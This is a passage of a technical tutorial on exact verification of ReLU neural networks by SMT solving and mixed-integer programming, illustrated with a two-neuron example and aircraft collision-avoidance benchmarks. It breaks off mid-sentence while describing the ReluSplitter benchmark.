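# The limits of exact verification and convex relaxation for neural-network controllers and perception

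## What it means to verify a system that contains a neural network

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Engineers have used it for decades on microprocessors, railway signalling and flight software, and more recently on neural networks. Networks now turn sensor readings into commands for drones, cars and walking robots, where one bad output can do physical harm. Engineers ordinarily check a network by running it on many inputs and examining the outputs. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) points out that no test set covers the effectively infinite input space, so a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on new inputs or on inputs chosen by an attacker.

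A verifier is a program that tries to cover all the inputs at once. Exact verifiers can settle any question of the right form given enough time, but they can take too long to be usable when the network is large or takes its input from a camera. Other verifiers replace the network with a simpler approximation that is guaranteed to include all of its behaviour. This is much faster, but the approximation is often too loose to prove properties that are true. Statistical methods provide a probability rather than a worst-case guarantee.

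### Networks and properties

A feedforward network computes its output one layer at a time. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. The most common activation function in verification work is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is one entry of one layer together with its ReLU. The last layer usually has no ReLU. Training sets the weights and biases, so they are known numbers when verification starts.

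The following network is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each free to take any value between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2)
- y = h1 + h2, the output

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls a neuron active if its ReLU's input is positive everywhere in the input set, inactive if that input is never positive, and unstable otherwise. A verifier can drop the max for an active neuron and replace an inactive neuron's output with zero. Unstable neurons cause most of the work, because the verifier has to allow for both cases. Both neurons of the two-neuron network are unstable over the whole square of inputs, since z1 and z2 each run from −2 to 2. The square's two diagonals, where z1 = 0 and z2 = 0, cut it into four triangles, and inside each triangle y is a linear function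 of x1 and x2. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear in this way, though the number of pieces can be enormous.

A property consists of a set of inputs X and a condition on the output, which is to say a set of acceptable outputs Y. It holds if every x in X gives an output in Y. For the two-neuron network X is the square, and there are two questions to ask:

1. Is y ≤ 2.5 for every input?
2. Is y ≤ 2.2 for every input?

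Testing is quick and suggests that both properties hold. The value of y is 2, 2, 0 and 0 at the four corners of the square and 0 at the centre, and it never exceeds 2 in further sampling. Both properties are in fact true, but the samples do not prove it. The second is harder to prove with most methods, because they prove an upper bound on y that may be well above its true maximum. The gap between the bound and the maximum is called the method's conservatism, and the second property leaves less room for it than the first.

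Researchers have worked mostly on local robustness. Here X is a small neighbourhood of one image, for instance every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε, and the condition is that the correct label scores higher than every other label. Liu and colleagues mostly take X to be a polytope, a region with flat sides. The neighbourhood in this example is a box, which is a polytope.

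Verifiers usually search for an input that lies in X and breaks the condition. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) expresses this search as a query of the form y > c, where y is the network's single output. For the first question above, the query is whether some point of the square gives y > 2.5. If the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT), the property holds. If it is satisfiable (SAT), the input that satisfies it is a counterexample, which confuses newcomers because "satisfiable" is the bad outcome. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes the file format that most tools share, which follows the same pattern. The file lists constraints on inputs and outputs, and the network is stored in a separate file.

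### Proved, refuted and unknown

A verifier can return three answers. "Proved" means that the property holds for every input in X. "Refuted" comes with a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once. For example, the point (1, 1), where y = 2, refutes the claim that y ≤ 1.9 on the square. "Unknown" means that the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

Suppose that a method can establish only y ≤ 2.4 for the two-neuron network. This bound settles the first question but not the second, because it doesn't rule out outputs between 2.2 and 2.4. The network never produces such outputs, but the method has lost the information needed to show this. The same can happen with any verifier that computes an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain all the outputs. If this set lies inside Y, the property holds. If part of it lies outside Y, the result is unknown,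 because that part may be an artefact of the approximation.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property to be true. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" never declares a false property true. Liu and colleagues use a stricter definition of completeness, under which the verifier never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. Taken together, these definitions mean that a complete verifier, given enough time, always proves a true property or finds a counterexample to a false one.

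A complete verifier is guaranteed to decide a property only if it has enough time, and in practice time is limited. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the annual competition for these tools, in which each problem instance consists of a network, a property and a timeout. A complete verifier that reaches the timeout returns no more than an incomplete one does. It might succeed with more time, however, whereas a method that computes one fixed bound will produce the same bound however long it is given. The competition penalizes wrong answers but not inconclusive ones. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

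Most solvers prove properties of a network as a function on the real numbers, but the computer that runs it rounds at every step. Roy and colleagues note that the first version of the shared format gave users no way to specify which of the two they meant. The difference is tiny for most networks, but it can be harmful. *No Soundness in the Real World* exploits the mismatch between the full-precision model and the deployed one to mislead every sound verifier known to its authors. A milder form of the problem has arisen in the competition, where some counterexamples are so close to the boundary that rounding decides whether they count. For 2026 the organisers stopped accepting inputs even slightly outside X. They still gave full points for a counterexample whose output missed the violation by no more than 0.0001, but did not let it overturn another tool's proof.

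### A network alone and a network in a loop

The discussion so far has covered a single pass through a network. A controller runs repeatedly, and each output changes the physical system it steers, which changes the controller's next input. Together, the controller and the physical system form a closed loop.

Aircraft collision avoidance is the standard example. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a benchmark called VerticalCAS, in which one aircraft receives advisories to climb or descend while another approaches on a level course. The state consists of the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate, the time until the two are no longer horizontally apart, and the last advisory. Once a second the following happens:

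1. The last advisory selects one of nine networks.
2. That network takes the three numbers and returns a score for each of nine advisories, and the highest score becomes the new advisory.
3. The pilot accelerates, choosing from the values that the advisory permits.
4. The equations of motion give the altitude and climb rate one second later.

The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of ten one-second steps, whatever permitted acceleration the pilot picks. The proof has to start from a set of states, here an altitude interval four feet wide with a handful of climb rates, and follow every advisory that any state in the set can trigger. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the system can be in at that time, given the starting set. The system is safe over those ten seconds if no reachable set includes a state in which the aircraft are 100 feet or less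 apart vertically.

Verifying the network alone does not show that the whole system is safe. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in which 45 networks compress a large table of turn advisories. One much-studied property of these networks is that they advise a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The aircraft can still collide when this property holds, because the turn may come too late or a later advisory may undo it. Bak and Tran analysed the whole control loop under the generous assumptions of perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories, and an intruder that only flies straight. Their search usually found a near mid-air collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system commanded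 a turn that took it back into that path.

Single-pass properties are still useful if they are derived from the behaviour of the whole system. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) consider a car in a crosswind. The car must never leave the road, assuming that the wind shifts by at most 1 unit per time step and the position sensor errs by at most 0.25. They work backwards through the equations of motion to a condition on the network f alone: whenever the current reading a and the previous reading b both lie within ±3.25, |f(a, b) + 2a − b| must be below 1.25. An ordinary network verifier can check this condition, and any network that satisfies it will keep the modelled car on the road for unlimited time under the same assumptions.

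When a controller relies on a camera, even the set of possible inputs is hard to define. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, study an aircraft taxiing down a runway. Its state consists of its distance from the centreline and its heading error. A network estimates both numbers from a wing camera's image, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering angle. "Within ten metres of the centreline" is easy to write down as a set of states, but the network receives 128 pixel values, and nobody has a formula for which combinations of them are pictures of a runway. The original images were 200 × 360 pixels in colour, and Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, list the reduction to 8 × 16 grey pixels among the simplifications that made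 the verification tractable.

### Three sizes

The "size" of a verification problem can mean the number of neurons, the dimension of the input set (how many inputs are free to vary), or the dimension of the physical state, which exists only when the network is part of a feedback loop. A claim that a method "scales" means little unless it is clear which of these is growing. Published figures often give the number of parameters (weights and biases) instead of the number of neurons, which is smaller.

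Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, use the second and third sizes to distinguish two kinds of controller. A state-based controller receives the state itself, so the two dimensions are equal, whereas a vision-based controller receives an observation with far more dimensions than the state. In one of their cases, a car must brake for an obstacle. Its state consists of a distance and a speed, and its camera produces an image of 32 × 32 pixels. Comparing some of the benchmarks shows that the three sizes have little to do with one another.

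| System | Network | Input dimension | State dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-neuron network | 2 neurons | 2 | no loop |
| VerticalCAS | 100 neurons in each of 9 networks | 3 | 3, plus the last advisory |
| Bak and Tran's collision avoidance | 300 neurons in each of 45 networks | 5 | 8 |
| Largest lattice network at VNN-COMP | 67 million parameters | 2 | no loop |
| Emergency braking, colour camera | 98,000 parameters (perception) | 3,072 pixel values | 2 |
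| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | about 150,000 | no loop |

Exact methods that split on neurons, such as SMT solving (a logical search through cases) and mixed-integer programming, are sensitive to the number of unstable neurons, meaning those that can be either active or inactive over the inputs being checked. The mixed-integer encoding has one binary variable for each unstable neuron, so k unstable neurons give up to 2^k combinations. Semidefinite relaxations also scale poorly because they need a matrix with a row for every neuron. Bound propagation, which passes linear bounds through the network layer by layer, can handle much larger networks but is more conservative.

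When a method cuts the input set into boxes, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten slices per input, two inputs need 100 boxes, five need 100,000, and the taxiing camera's 128 pixels need 10^128. Katz and colleagues give this growth as a reason not to apply such methods directly to images. Some tools can split either inputs or neurons, depending on the problem. For example, PyRAT, a competition entrant, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

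The first two sizes also interact. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, prove that networks with one hidden layer can be verified exactly in time that grows polynomially with the number of neurons if the input dimension is fixed, but the input dimension appears in the exponent. For deeper networks, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, state that the number of linear pieces grows as n^((ℓ−1)d), with n neurons per hidden layer, ℓ layers counting the output, and d inputs. The two-neuron network has n = 2, ℓ = 2 and d = 2, which gives 4, the four triangles. One of Bak and Tran's networks, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five inputs, gives 50^30, or about 10^51. This is an upper bound, and real networks may have far fewer pieces, but it explains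 why nobody proposes to list them.

Reachability analysis of a closed loop is sensitive to the number of state variables, which ranges from 2 to 12 in Sasaki and colleagues' benchmarks. It is also sensitive to the number of time steps, because the approximation error from each step carries over to the next. Bak and Tran's first attempt at a full proof divided the unsafe states by position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and vertical motion, which produced 1,267,200 pieces even with a coarse grid. Their method rounds the state to a grid point and runs the network there, so it works for a network of any size or architecture, and its difficulty depends entirely on the number of grid points.

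Statistical methods also only run the system, so they are the least sensitive to all three sizes. The verifier NNV's competition entry includes one for this reason. It scales better to larger networks and inputs than NNV's set-based analysis, but its guarantee is only probabilistic.

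## SMT solving and why the problem is hard in the worst case

The simplest exact method goes through every combination of active and inactive neurons. One such combination, with a choice for every neuron, is an activation pattern. Fixing the pattern removes every max from the network and leaves a linear function on a region with flat sides. Linear programming, the standard technique for maximising a linear function under linear constraints, then finds the maximum on that region quickly. The two-neuron network has four patterns, one for each triangle of the square (with x1 running left to right and x2 running upwards):

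| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Triangle | y | Maximum of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | right | 2·x1 | 2, along the whole right edge |
| active | inactive | top | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| inactive | active | bottom | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| inactive | inactive | left | 0 | 0 |

The maximum of y is therefore exactly 2, so both y ≤ 2.5 and y ≤ 2.2 hold.

A network with k unstable neurons can have up to 2^k patterns, but it cannot produce all of them if it has few inputs. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches between active and inactive along a straight line, and n lines cut a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces, so ten neurons give at most 56 patterns instead of 1,024. With d inputs, the limit grows roughly as n^d. For one layer of 300 neurons and five inputs, it is about 2 × 10^10, whereas 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90. With at least as many inputs as neurons,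 all 2^n patterns can occur. Extra layers also raise the limit, which is why the upper bound for the six-layer collision-avoidance networks reached 10^51.

SMT solvers try to rule out many patterns at once. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula has a solution when its parts are statements in some mathematical theory, such as linear inequalities over the real numbers. In the typical architecture, known as DPLL(T), a SAT engine handles the "and", "or" and "not" of the formula and picks which alternatives to try, and a theory solver checks whether the inequalities picked so far have a common solution.

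A general-purpose SMT solver can accept a ReLU network if the user encodes each ReLU, with input z and output h, as a choice between two cases, either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. In practice, the SAT engine then enumerates combinations of these cases, which limited the approach to networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons before 2017.

### Reluplex

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, moved the ReLU into the theory solver, so that the SAT engine does not have to choose a case for every neuron at the outset. Their algorithm extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programming. Simplex keeps a value for every variable, makes sure the values satisfy all the linear equations, and shifts variables that lie outside their bounds until none does or until it can show that no solution exists. Reluplex works as follows:

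1. Encode the network and the negated property. Each neuron gets two variables, z for the input of its ReLU and h for the output. The weights and biases become linear equations, and the input set becomes bounds on the inputs. The negated property adds one more constraint.
2. Run simplex on the linear constraints alone, as if z and h had nothing to do with each other.
3. Look for a neuron where h differs from max(0, z). Repair it by changing either z or h, and let simplex fix any bounds this has broken.
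4. If the same neuron keeps breaking, split on it. One branch adds z ≥ 0 and h = z, the other z ≤ 0 and h = 0.

If the search finds values that satisfy every constraint, the input values among them are a counterexample. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the property is true.

For the two-neuron network, repairs alone can find a counterexample to a false claim, without a split. Suppose the claim is that y always stays below 1.9. The negated property is y ≥ 1.9, and all variables start at 0. In one possible run, simplex first raises y to 1.9 by setting h1 = 1.9. This breaks the first ReLU, since z1 is still 0, so the algorithm raises z1 to 1.9, and simplex restores the equation z1 = x1 + x2 by setting x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.9. Now z2 = x1 − x2 = 0.1 but h2 = 0, so the algorithm raises h2 to 0.1. This brings y to 2, which still satisfies y ≥ 1.9. Every constraint now holds, so (1, 0.9) is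 a counterexample.

The true property y ≤ 2.2 needs splits. Here the query is y ≥ 2.2, so h1 + h2 has to reach 2.2. While both neurons are active, z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which cannot exceed 2, and each repair to one neuron breaks the other. After a fixed number of failed repairs (five in the original implementation) the algorithm splits on neuron 1:

- If neuron 1 is inactive, y = h2. Since z2 is at most 2, so is h2, and y cannot reach 2.2. This branch needs no further split.
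- If neuron 1 is active, the bounds alone settle nothing, so the algorithm splits on neuron 2. With neuron 2 active, y = 2·x1 ≤ 2. With neuron 2 inactive, y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2.

This completes the search in three cases instead of four. The saving is trivial here but grows quickly with network size, because closing a branch early eliminates every pattern below it.

Much of Reluplex's speed comes from two further techniques. The first is to keep deriving tighter bounds on the variables. When the bounds show that some z cannot change sign, that neuron is no longer unstable and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, they didn't need to split on the rest. The second is conflict analysis. If a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but already follows from the first five, the solver can undo splits eight, seven and six together instead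 of trying their alternatives one by one.

The implementation used ordinary floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and restored the equations when the error grew too large. The designers acknowledged that these checks raise confidence in the answers but do not guarantee soundness.

### The collision-avoidance networks

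The test case was ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance prototype that Bak and Tran later found unsafe as a closed loop. Its networks take up less than 3 MB and replaced a table of more than 2 GB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The advisory with the lowest score is selected.

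Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries that all had solutions, with a limit of four hours each. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none of them, and Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each and timed out on every query that required splitting. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties that matter for the aircraft, and the table gives some of the results.

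| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the proofs |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two variants) | 42 for each variant | all proved | 11 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | none reported |
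| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that simulations had also revealed. In all these runs, the maximum depth of nested splits averaged at most 69, well below the 300 neurons, so the search never came close to visiting every pattern.

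In a separate test of local robustness, proof time rose steeply with the size of the input set. Around one input point, proving that no change of up to 0.01 in any input alters the advisory took 6 seconds. Proving the same property for changes of up to 0.1 took 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, on the same network. A larger box leaves more neurons unstable.

These times are now out of date. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) still wrote that finding the smallest harmful change to a single input of such a network could take several hours. The competition reported by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, used 186 pairs of an ACAS Xu network and a property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three tools solved all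 186, and three did so again in 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues. The best verifiers can no longer be told apart by their results on networks of this size, at least for properties of a single forward pass.

### Marabou and NeuralSAT

Marabou began as a rewrite of Reluplex and has since replaced most of it. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a solver that still splits on neurons but no longer repairs them one at a time. Its default procedure, DeepSoI, adds up how far each neuron is from satisfying h = max(0, z) and searches for values that bring this total to zero. A total of zero means a counterexample exists. For the query y ≥ 2.2 on the two-neuron network, the total cannot fall below 0.2, because the two ReLUs together produce at most 2. The search therefore stalls, and the solver has to split on a neuron. It picks the one with the largest estimated effect on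 the total, whereas Reluplex splits on one that has needed too many repairs.

Marabou also uses bounds much more heavily than Reluplex. Each time the search reaches a new state, Marabou propagates the latest bounds on every variable through the whole network and passes the tighter bounds back to the search. Reluplex represented the network only as a set of equations and derived bounds from them row by row. Another change was to express every split as a change in a variable's bounds, so that splitting never adds an equation. Wu and colleagues found that avoiding new equations cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half.

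When Marabou finds no counterexample, it can produce a certificate that a separate program checks. The certificate is a tree with one node per search state. Each leaf holds multipliers that combine the linear constraints into a single equation that clearly cannot hold within the variables' bounds. This reduces the doubt left by floating-point arithmetic, since a checker is far simpler than a solver. In 2024, certificates worked with only some of Marabou's features, and not with its parallel mode.

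NeuralSAT, developed at George Mason University, borrows a different idea from SAT solving, conflict-driven clause learning. Reluplex used conflicts to decide how far to backtrack. A clause-learning solver also records the reason for each conflict as a new constraint. Suppose the solver has fixed the states of 40 neurons and reaches a contradiction that involves only ten of them. It adds a clause that forbids this combination of ten states, which excludes one in 1,024 of all patterns, and it never again enters a branch that contains that combination. Kaulen and colleagues describe NeuralSAT as pairing this mechanism with a theory solver that checks feasibility by abstraction, so it over-approximates the network's behaviour instead of following it exactly at every step. NeuralSAT came fourth of thirteen tools in the main track of the 2026 competition. Marabou's developers were still working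 on full clause learning in 2024, and Marabou did not enter in 2026.

### From 3-SAT to a neural network

Better engineering made the ACAS Xu networks easy to verify, but it may not do the same for every network, because Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time.

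The verification problem is in NP because a proposed solution is an input to the network, and checking it takes one run of the network. To prove that the problem is also NP-hard, it is enough to translate one known NP-complete problem into it, usually 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has v variables, each true or false, and c clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment makes all the clauses true.

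The SAT ReLU benchmark in the 2025 competition carries out this translation with one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and each clause becomes one hidden neuron. Take the clause "p or q or not r". Its neuron computes

u = ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)) = ReLU(r − p − q)

which is 1 when p and q are false and r is true, the only assignment that violates the clause, and 0 for every other assignment. The first output is y1 = 1 − (the sum of all the u's), so y1 ≥ 1 exactly when every clause holds.

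There is a gap in this, because a verifier works with real numbers and may set an input to a half. If every input is a half, the three literals of each clause add up to 1.5, every u is 0, and any formula at all appears to have a solution. A second group of neurons closes the gap. For each input x in [0, 1], two neurons suffice to compute

ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1/2)

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1/2 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The second output, y2, is the sum of these terms, and the condition y2 ≤ 0 forces every input to be exactly 0 or 1. (The original proof uses a different expression for this purpose, and as printed it excludes nothing, since an input of a half passes its test too. The pair of neurons above repairs the argument.)

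For a formula with v variables and c clauses, the finished network has v inputs, c + 2v hidden neurons and two outputs, so 100 variables and 300 clauses give 100 inputs and 500 hidden neurons. Some input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 if and only if the formula has a solution. A verifier that ran in polynomial time on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT, and so every problem in NP, in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm, no such verifier exists.

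A small extension of the construction shows that approximating the maximum output is also hard. Add one more neuron that computes w = ReLU(y1 − M·y2), with M = 3c, and let the inputs range over [0, 1]. If the formula has a solution, the maximum of w is exactly 1, reached at that solution. If it has none, w is 0 everywhere. In that case, at least one clause fails whenever all inputs are 0 or 1, so y1 ≤ 0 there, and moving an input away from 0 or 1 raises y1 by no more than the penalty M·y2 subtracts. An upper bound guaranteed to be within any fixed factor of the true maximum would therefore be enough to decide whether the formula has a solution. So if P ≠ NP, every sound method that runs in polynomial time must be arbitrarily loose, in relative terms, on some networks. This limit applies to the fast relaxations in later sections.

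### The worst case and the typical case

The hardness proof needs one input for every variable of the formula, so its hard instances have many inputs, and we can infer little from it about a controller with five. Ferlez and Shoukry showed that such a controller can be verified in polynomial time if it has one hidden layer, although this may still take too long in practice. Networks that process camera images have thousands of inputs, so they lack this guarantee.

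NP-completeness also concerns the hardest instances of each size, and typical ones may be far easier. The SAT ReLU benchmark is a good test of this, because its networks come directly from the construction in the proof. It contains 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't, each with between 2 and 100 variables. NeuralSAT, CORA and α,β-CROWN solved all 100 within the time limit in 2025. They could not have tried all 2^100 assignments of the largest formulas in that time, so they must have ruled out nearly all of them without trying each one. However, the formulas are random rather than worst-case, and they have between one and five clauses per variable. Those with few clauses usually have many solutions and are easy to satisfy.

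The other tools did less well, and their results were uneven. PyRAT found a counterexample for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved only 9 of the 50 unsatisfiable ones. Such an imbalance is generally to be expected, because one input is enough to refute a property, whereas a proof may have to cover every branch of the search. A certificate of the kind Marabou produces also grows with the number of branches.

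Trained networks can be easier still. SuperSimple, an entrant in the 2026 competition, searches for a counterexample by gradient methods, then computes bounds on the output without splitting into cases. Ladner and colleagues report that it settled 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances. About half of a benchmark that once looked demanding therefore needs no case analysis, and the computational burden of exact verification comes from the other half. Complexity theory gives no way to tell in advance whether a new network and property will need case analysis.

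### Smooth functions and spurious counterexamples

Everything so far depends on the ReLU having two linear pieces. A sigmoid or tanh activation is curved everywhere, so no finite number of splits turns the network into a set of linear problems. Marabou replaces the curve with linear bounds. If this produces a counterexample that does not hold for the real function, Marabou tightens the bounds around that point and tries again. The same difficulty arises when the physical system's equations contain products, sines or exponentials.

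One response is to keep the nonlinear part away from the solver. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, studied a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin from five measurements of a patient. The drug's concentration follows an exponential curve after each dose, but Marabou accepts only linear properties. They showed that the peak of the curve is proportional to the dose, which makes the condition on the network linear, and replaced the condition's irrational constants with safe approximations. They then proved in Rocq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, that this condition keeps the concentration below the toxic level after any number of doses.

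The alternative is a solver that accepts nonlinear functions directly. The best known is dReal, which is δ-complete, a weaker guarantee than completeness. The user picks a small positive number δ, and the solver gives one of two answers. "Unsat" reliably means that the query has no solution. "δ-sat" means only that the query has a solution after every constraint is loosened by δ. The original query may have none, in which case the point the solver returns is a spurious counterexample.

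Suppose the property for the two-neuron network is y < 2.001, which is true, and δ is 0.01. The query is y ≥ 2.001, and loosening it gives y ≥ 1.991. The point (1, 1) satisfies this, so the solver may return "δ-sat" although y never exceeds 2. A smaller δ, such as 0.0001, removes the problem but lengthens the search. If the property is y ≤ 2, which is true with no margin, the loosened query has a solution for every positive δ, so the solver may never confirm the property.

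Spurious counterexamples are most harmful when a program uses them as training data. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) discusses methods that train a network to serve as a safety certificate, a function of the system's state whose values prove that the system stays out of danger. A solver looks for states where the certificate fails, the training program adds them to its data, and the cycle repeats until the solver finds none. A spurious counterexample makes the program correct a certificate that may already be valid, which adds rounds. Each round also takes more computation as the state gains dimensions, and Kong and colleagues cite this poor scaling as another drawback of using an SMT solver in the training loop.

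## Mixed-integer programming and branch and bound

An SMT solver determines whether any input breaks the property. Mixed-integer programming treats the same question as the optimisation problem of finding the largest output the network can produce. The solver maintains an upper bound on that output throughout the search and proves the property once the bound drops below the threshold. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Airlines and power companies have long used MILPs for scheduling, so verification researchers could use mature commercial solvers.

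### A binary variable for each unstable neuron

Take a ReLU with input z and output h, and suppose that z always lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, with l < 0 < u. The encoding adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four linear constraints:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z, this gives h = z, and h ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. If a = 0, the constraint h ≤ u·a becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. The variable a therefore indicates whether the neuron is active, and the encoding is exact. Only unstable neurons need this binary variable. The encoding is usually called "big-M", after the large constant M that modellers often write in place of u and −l.

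In the two-neuron network, z1 and z2 both run from −2 to 2. The program maximises h1 + h2 over the square of inputs, subject to these constraints for neuron 1 and the same four for neuron 2:

- h1 ≥ 0 and h1 ≥ z1
- h1 ≤ 2·a1
- h1 ≤ z1 + 2·(1 − a1)

A solver first drops the integrality condition and lets a1 and a2 take any value from 0 to 1. This leaves an ordinary linear program. It is a relaxation, so its maximum can't be lower than the true one. For a given z, the two upper limits on h cross where a = (z + 2)/4, and there h = 1 + z/2, which is the top edge of the "triangle relaxation" discussed in the next section. Adding the two neurons gives

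y ≤ 2 + (z1 + z2)/2 = 2 + x1 ≤ 3

The true maximum is 2. At the point (1, 0), for example, the relaxation sets a1 = a2 = 3/4 and h1 = h2 = 1.5, whereas the network computes h1 = h2 = 1. A bound of 3 proves neither y ≤ 2.5 nor y ≤ 2.2.

### A tree with three leaves

Branch and bound improves on this by fixing one binary variable at a time. The solver picks a neuron whose a is fractional, creates one case with a = 0 and one with a = 1, and solves the relaxation again in each. It closes a case when its bound is at or below the threshold and splits it again otherwise. For y ≤ 2.2, the search goes as follows:

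| Case | Bound on y | Where the relaxation reaches it | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 3 | right edge of the square | split on neuron 1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 2 | (1, −1) | close |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 3 | (1, 1) | split on neuron 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | 2 | (1, 1) | close |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2 | right edge of the square | close |

The first split leaves the bound at 3 in the case z1 ≥ 0. Neuron 1 is now exact, but z2 can still be anything from −2 to 2, so the relaxation of neuron 2 is as loose as before. At (1, 1), the true values are h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, but the relaxation allows h2 = 1. Splitting on neuron 2 removes this error, and all three leaves then have a bound of 2, which proves both properties.

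Reluplex closed the same three cases, but branch and bound also computes an upper bound on the output for each case. The largest bound among the open and closed cases holds for the whole network, so a search that runs out of time still gives a valid upper bound. A property with a wide margin also takes less computation to prove. Proving y ≤ 3 requires no splits, whereas finding the exact maximum requires splitting until the upper bound equals an output the network produces.

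### Loose bounds and unstable neurons

The encoding is exact as long as z always stays between l and u, however loose these bounds are. But looser bounds weaken the relaxation, which makes the tree larger. If the program used −10 and 10 for both neurons instead of −2 and 2, the relaxation would allow h up to 5 + z/2, and the first bound on y would be 11. The case z1 ≤ 0, which closed at once with the tight bounds, would have a bound of 6 and need a further split, so the tree would have four leaves instead of three.

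Tight bounds are easy to find in the first layer but not in later ones. Suppose the network had a second layer containing a neuron with input y − 3. Interval arithmetic, which adds up the extremes of each term, puts h1 and h2 between 0 and 2 and therefore y between 0 and 4. The new neuron appears unstable because these bounds allow its input to range from −3 to 1. The linear program above shows that y ≤ 3, so the input is at most 0 and the neuron is inactive. Solving one linear program has removed a binary variable and halved the number of activation patterns the search might have to visit.

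Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made this practical for image classifiers. They first computed bounds for every neuron by a quick method, then solved linear programs only for the neurons that those bounds left unstable. They verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, whereas the ACAS Xu networks that Reluplex handled had 300. This was feasible because training for robustness had left nearly all the neurons stable over the small neighbourhoods in question, so the solver did not have to branch on 100,000 binary variables, which no solver could have done. Solving time depended more on the number of neurons that remained unstable than on the size of the network.

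The ReluSplitter benchmark in the annual competition targets this dependence. Its designers take a network and a property and generate a second network that computes the same function with more unstable neurons. One way to do this is to use the identity

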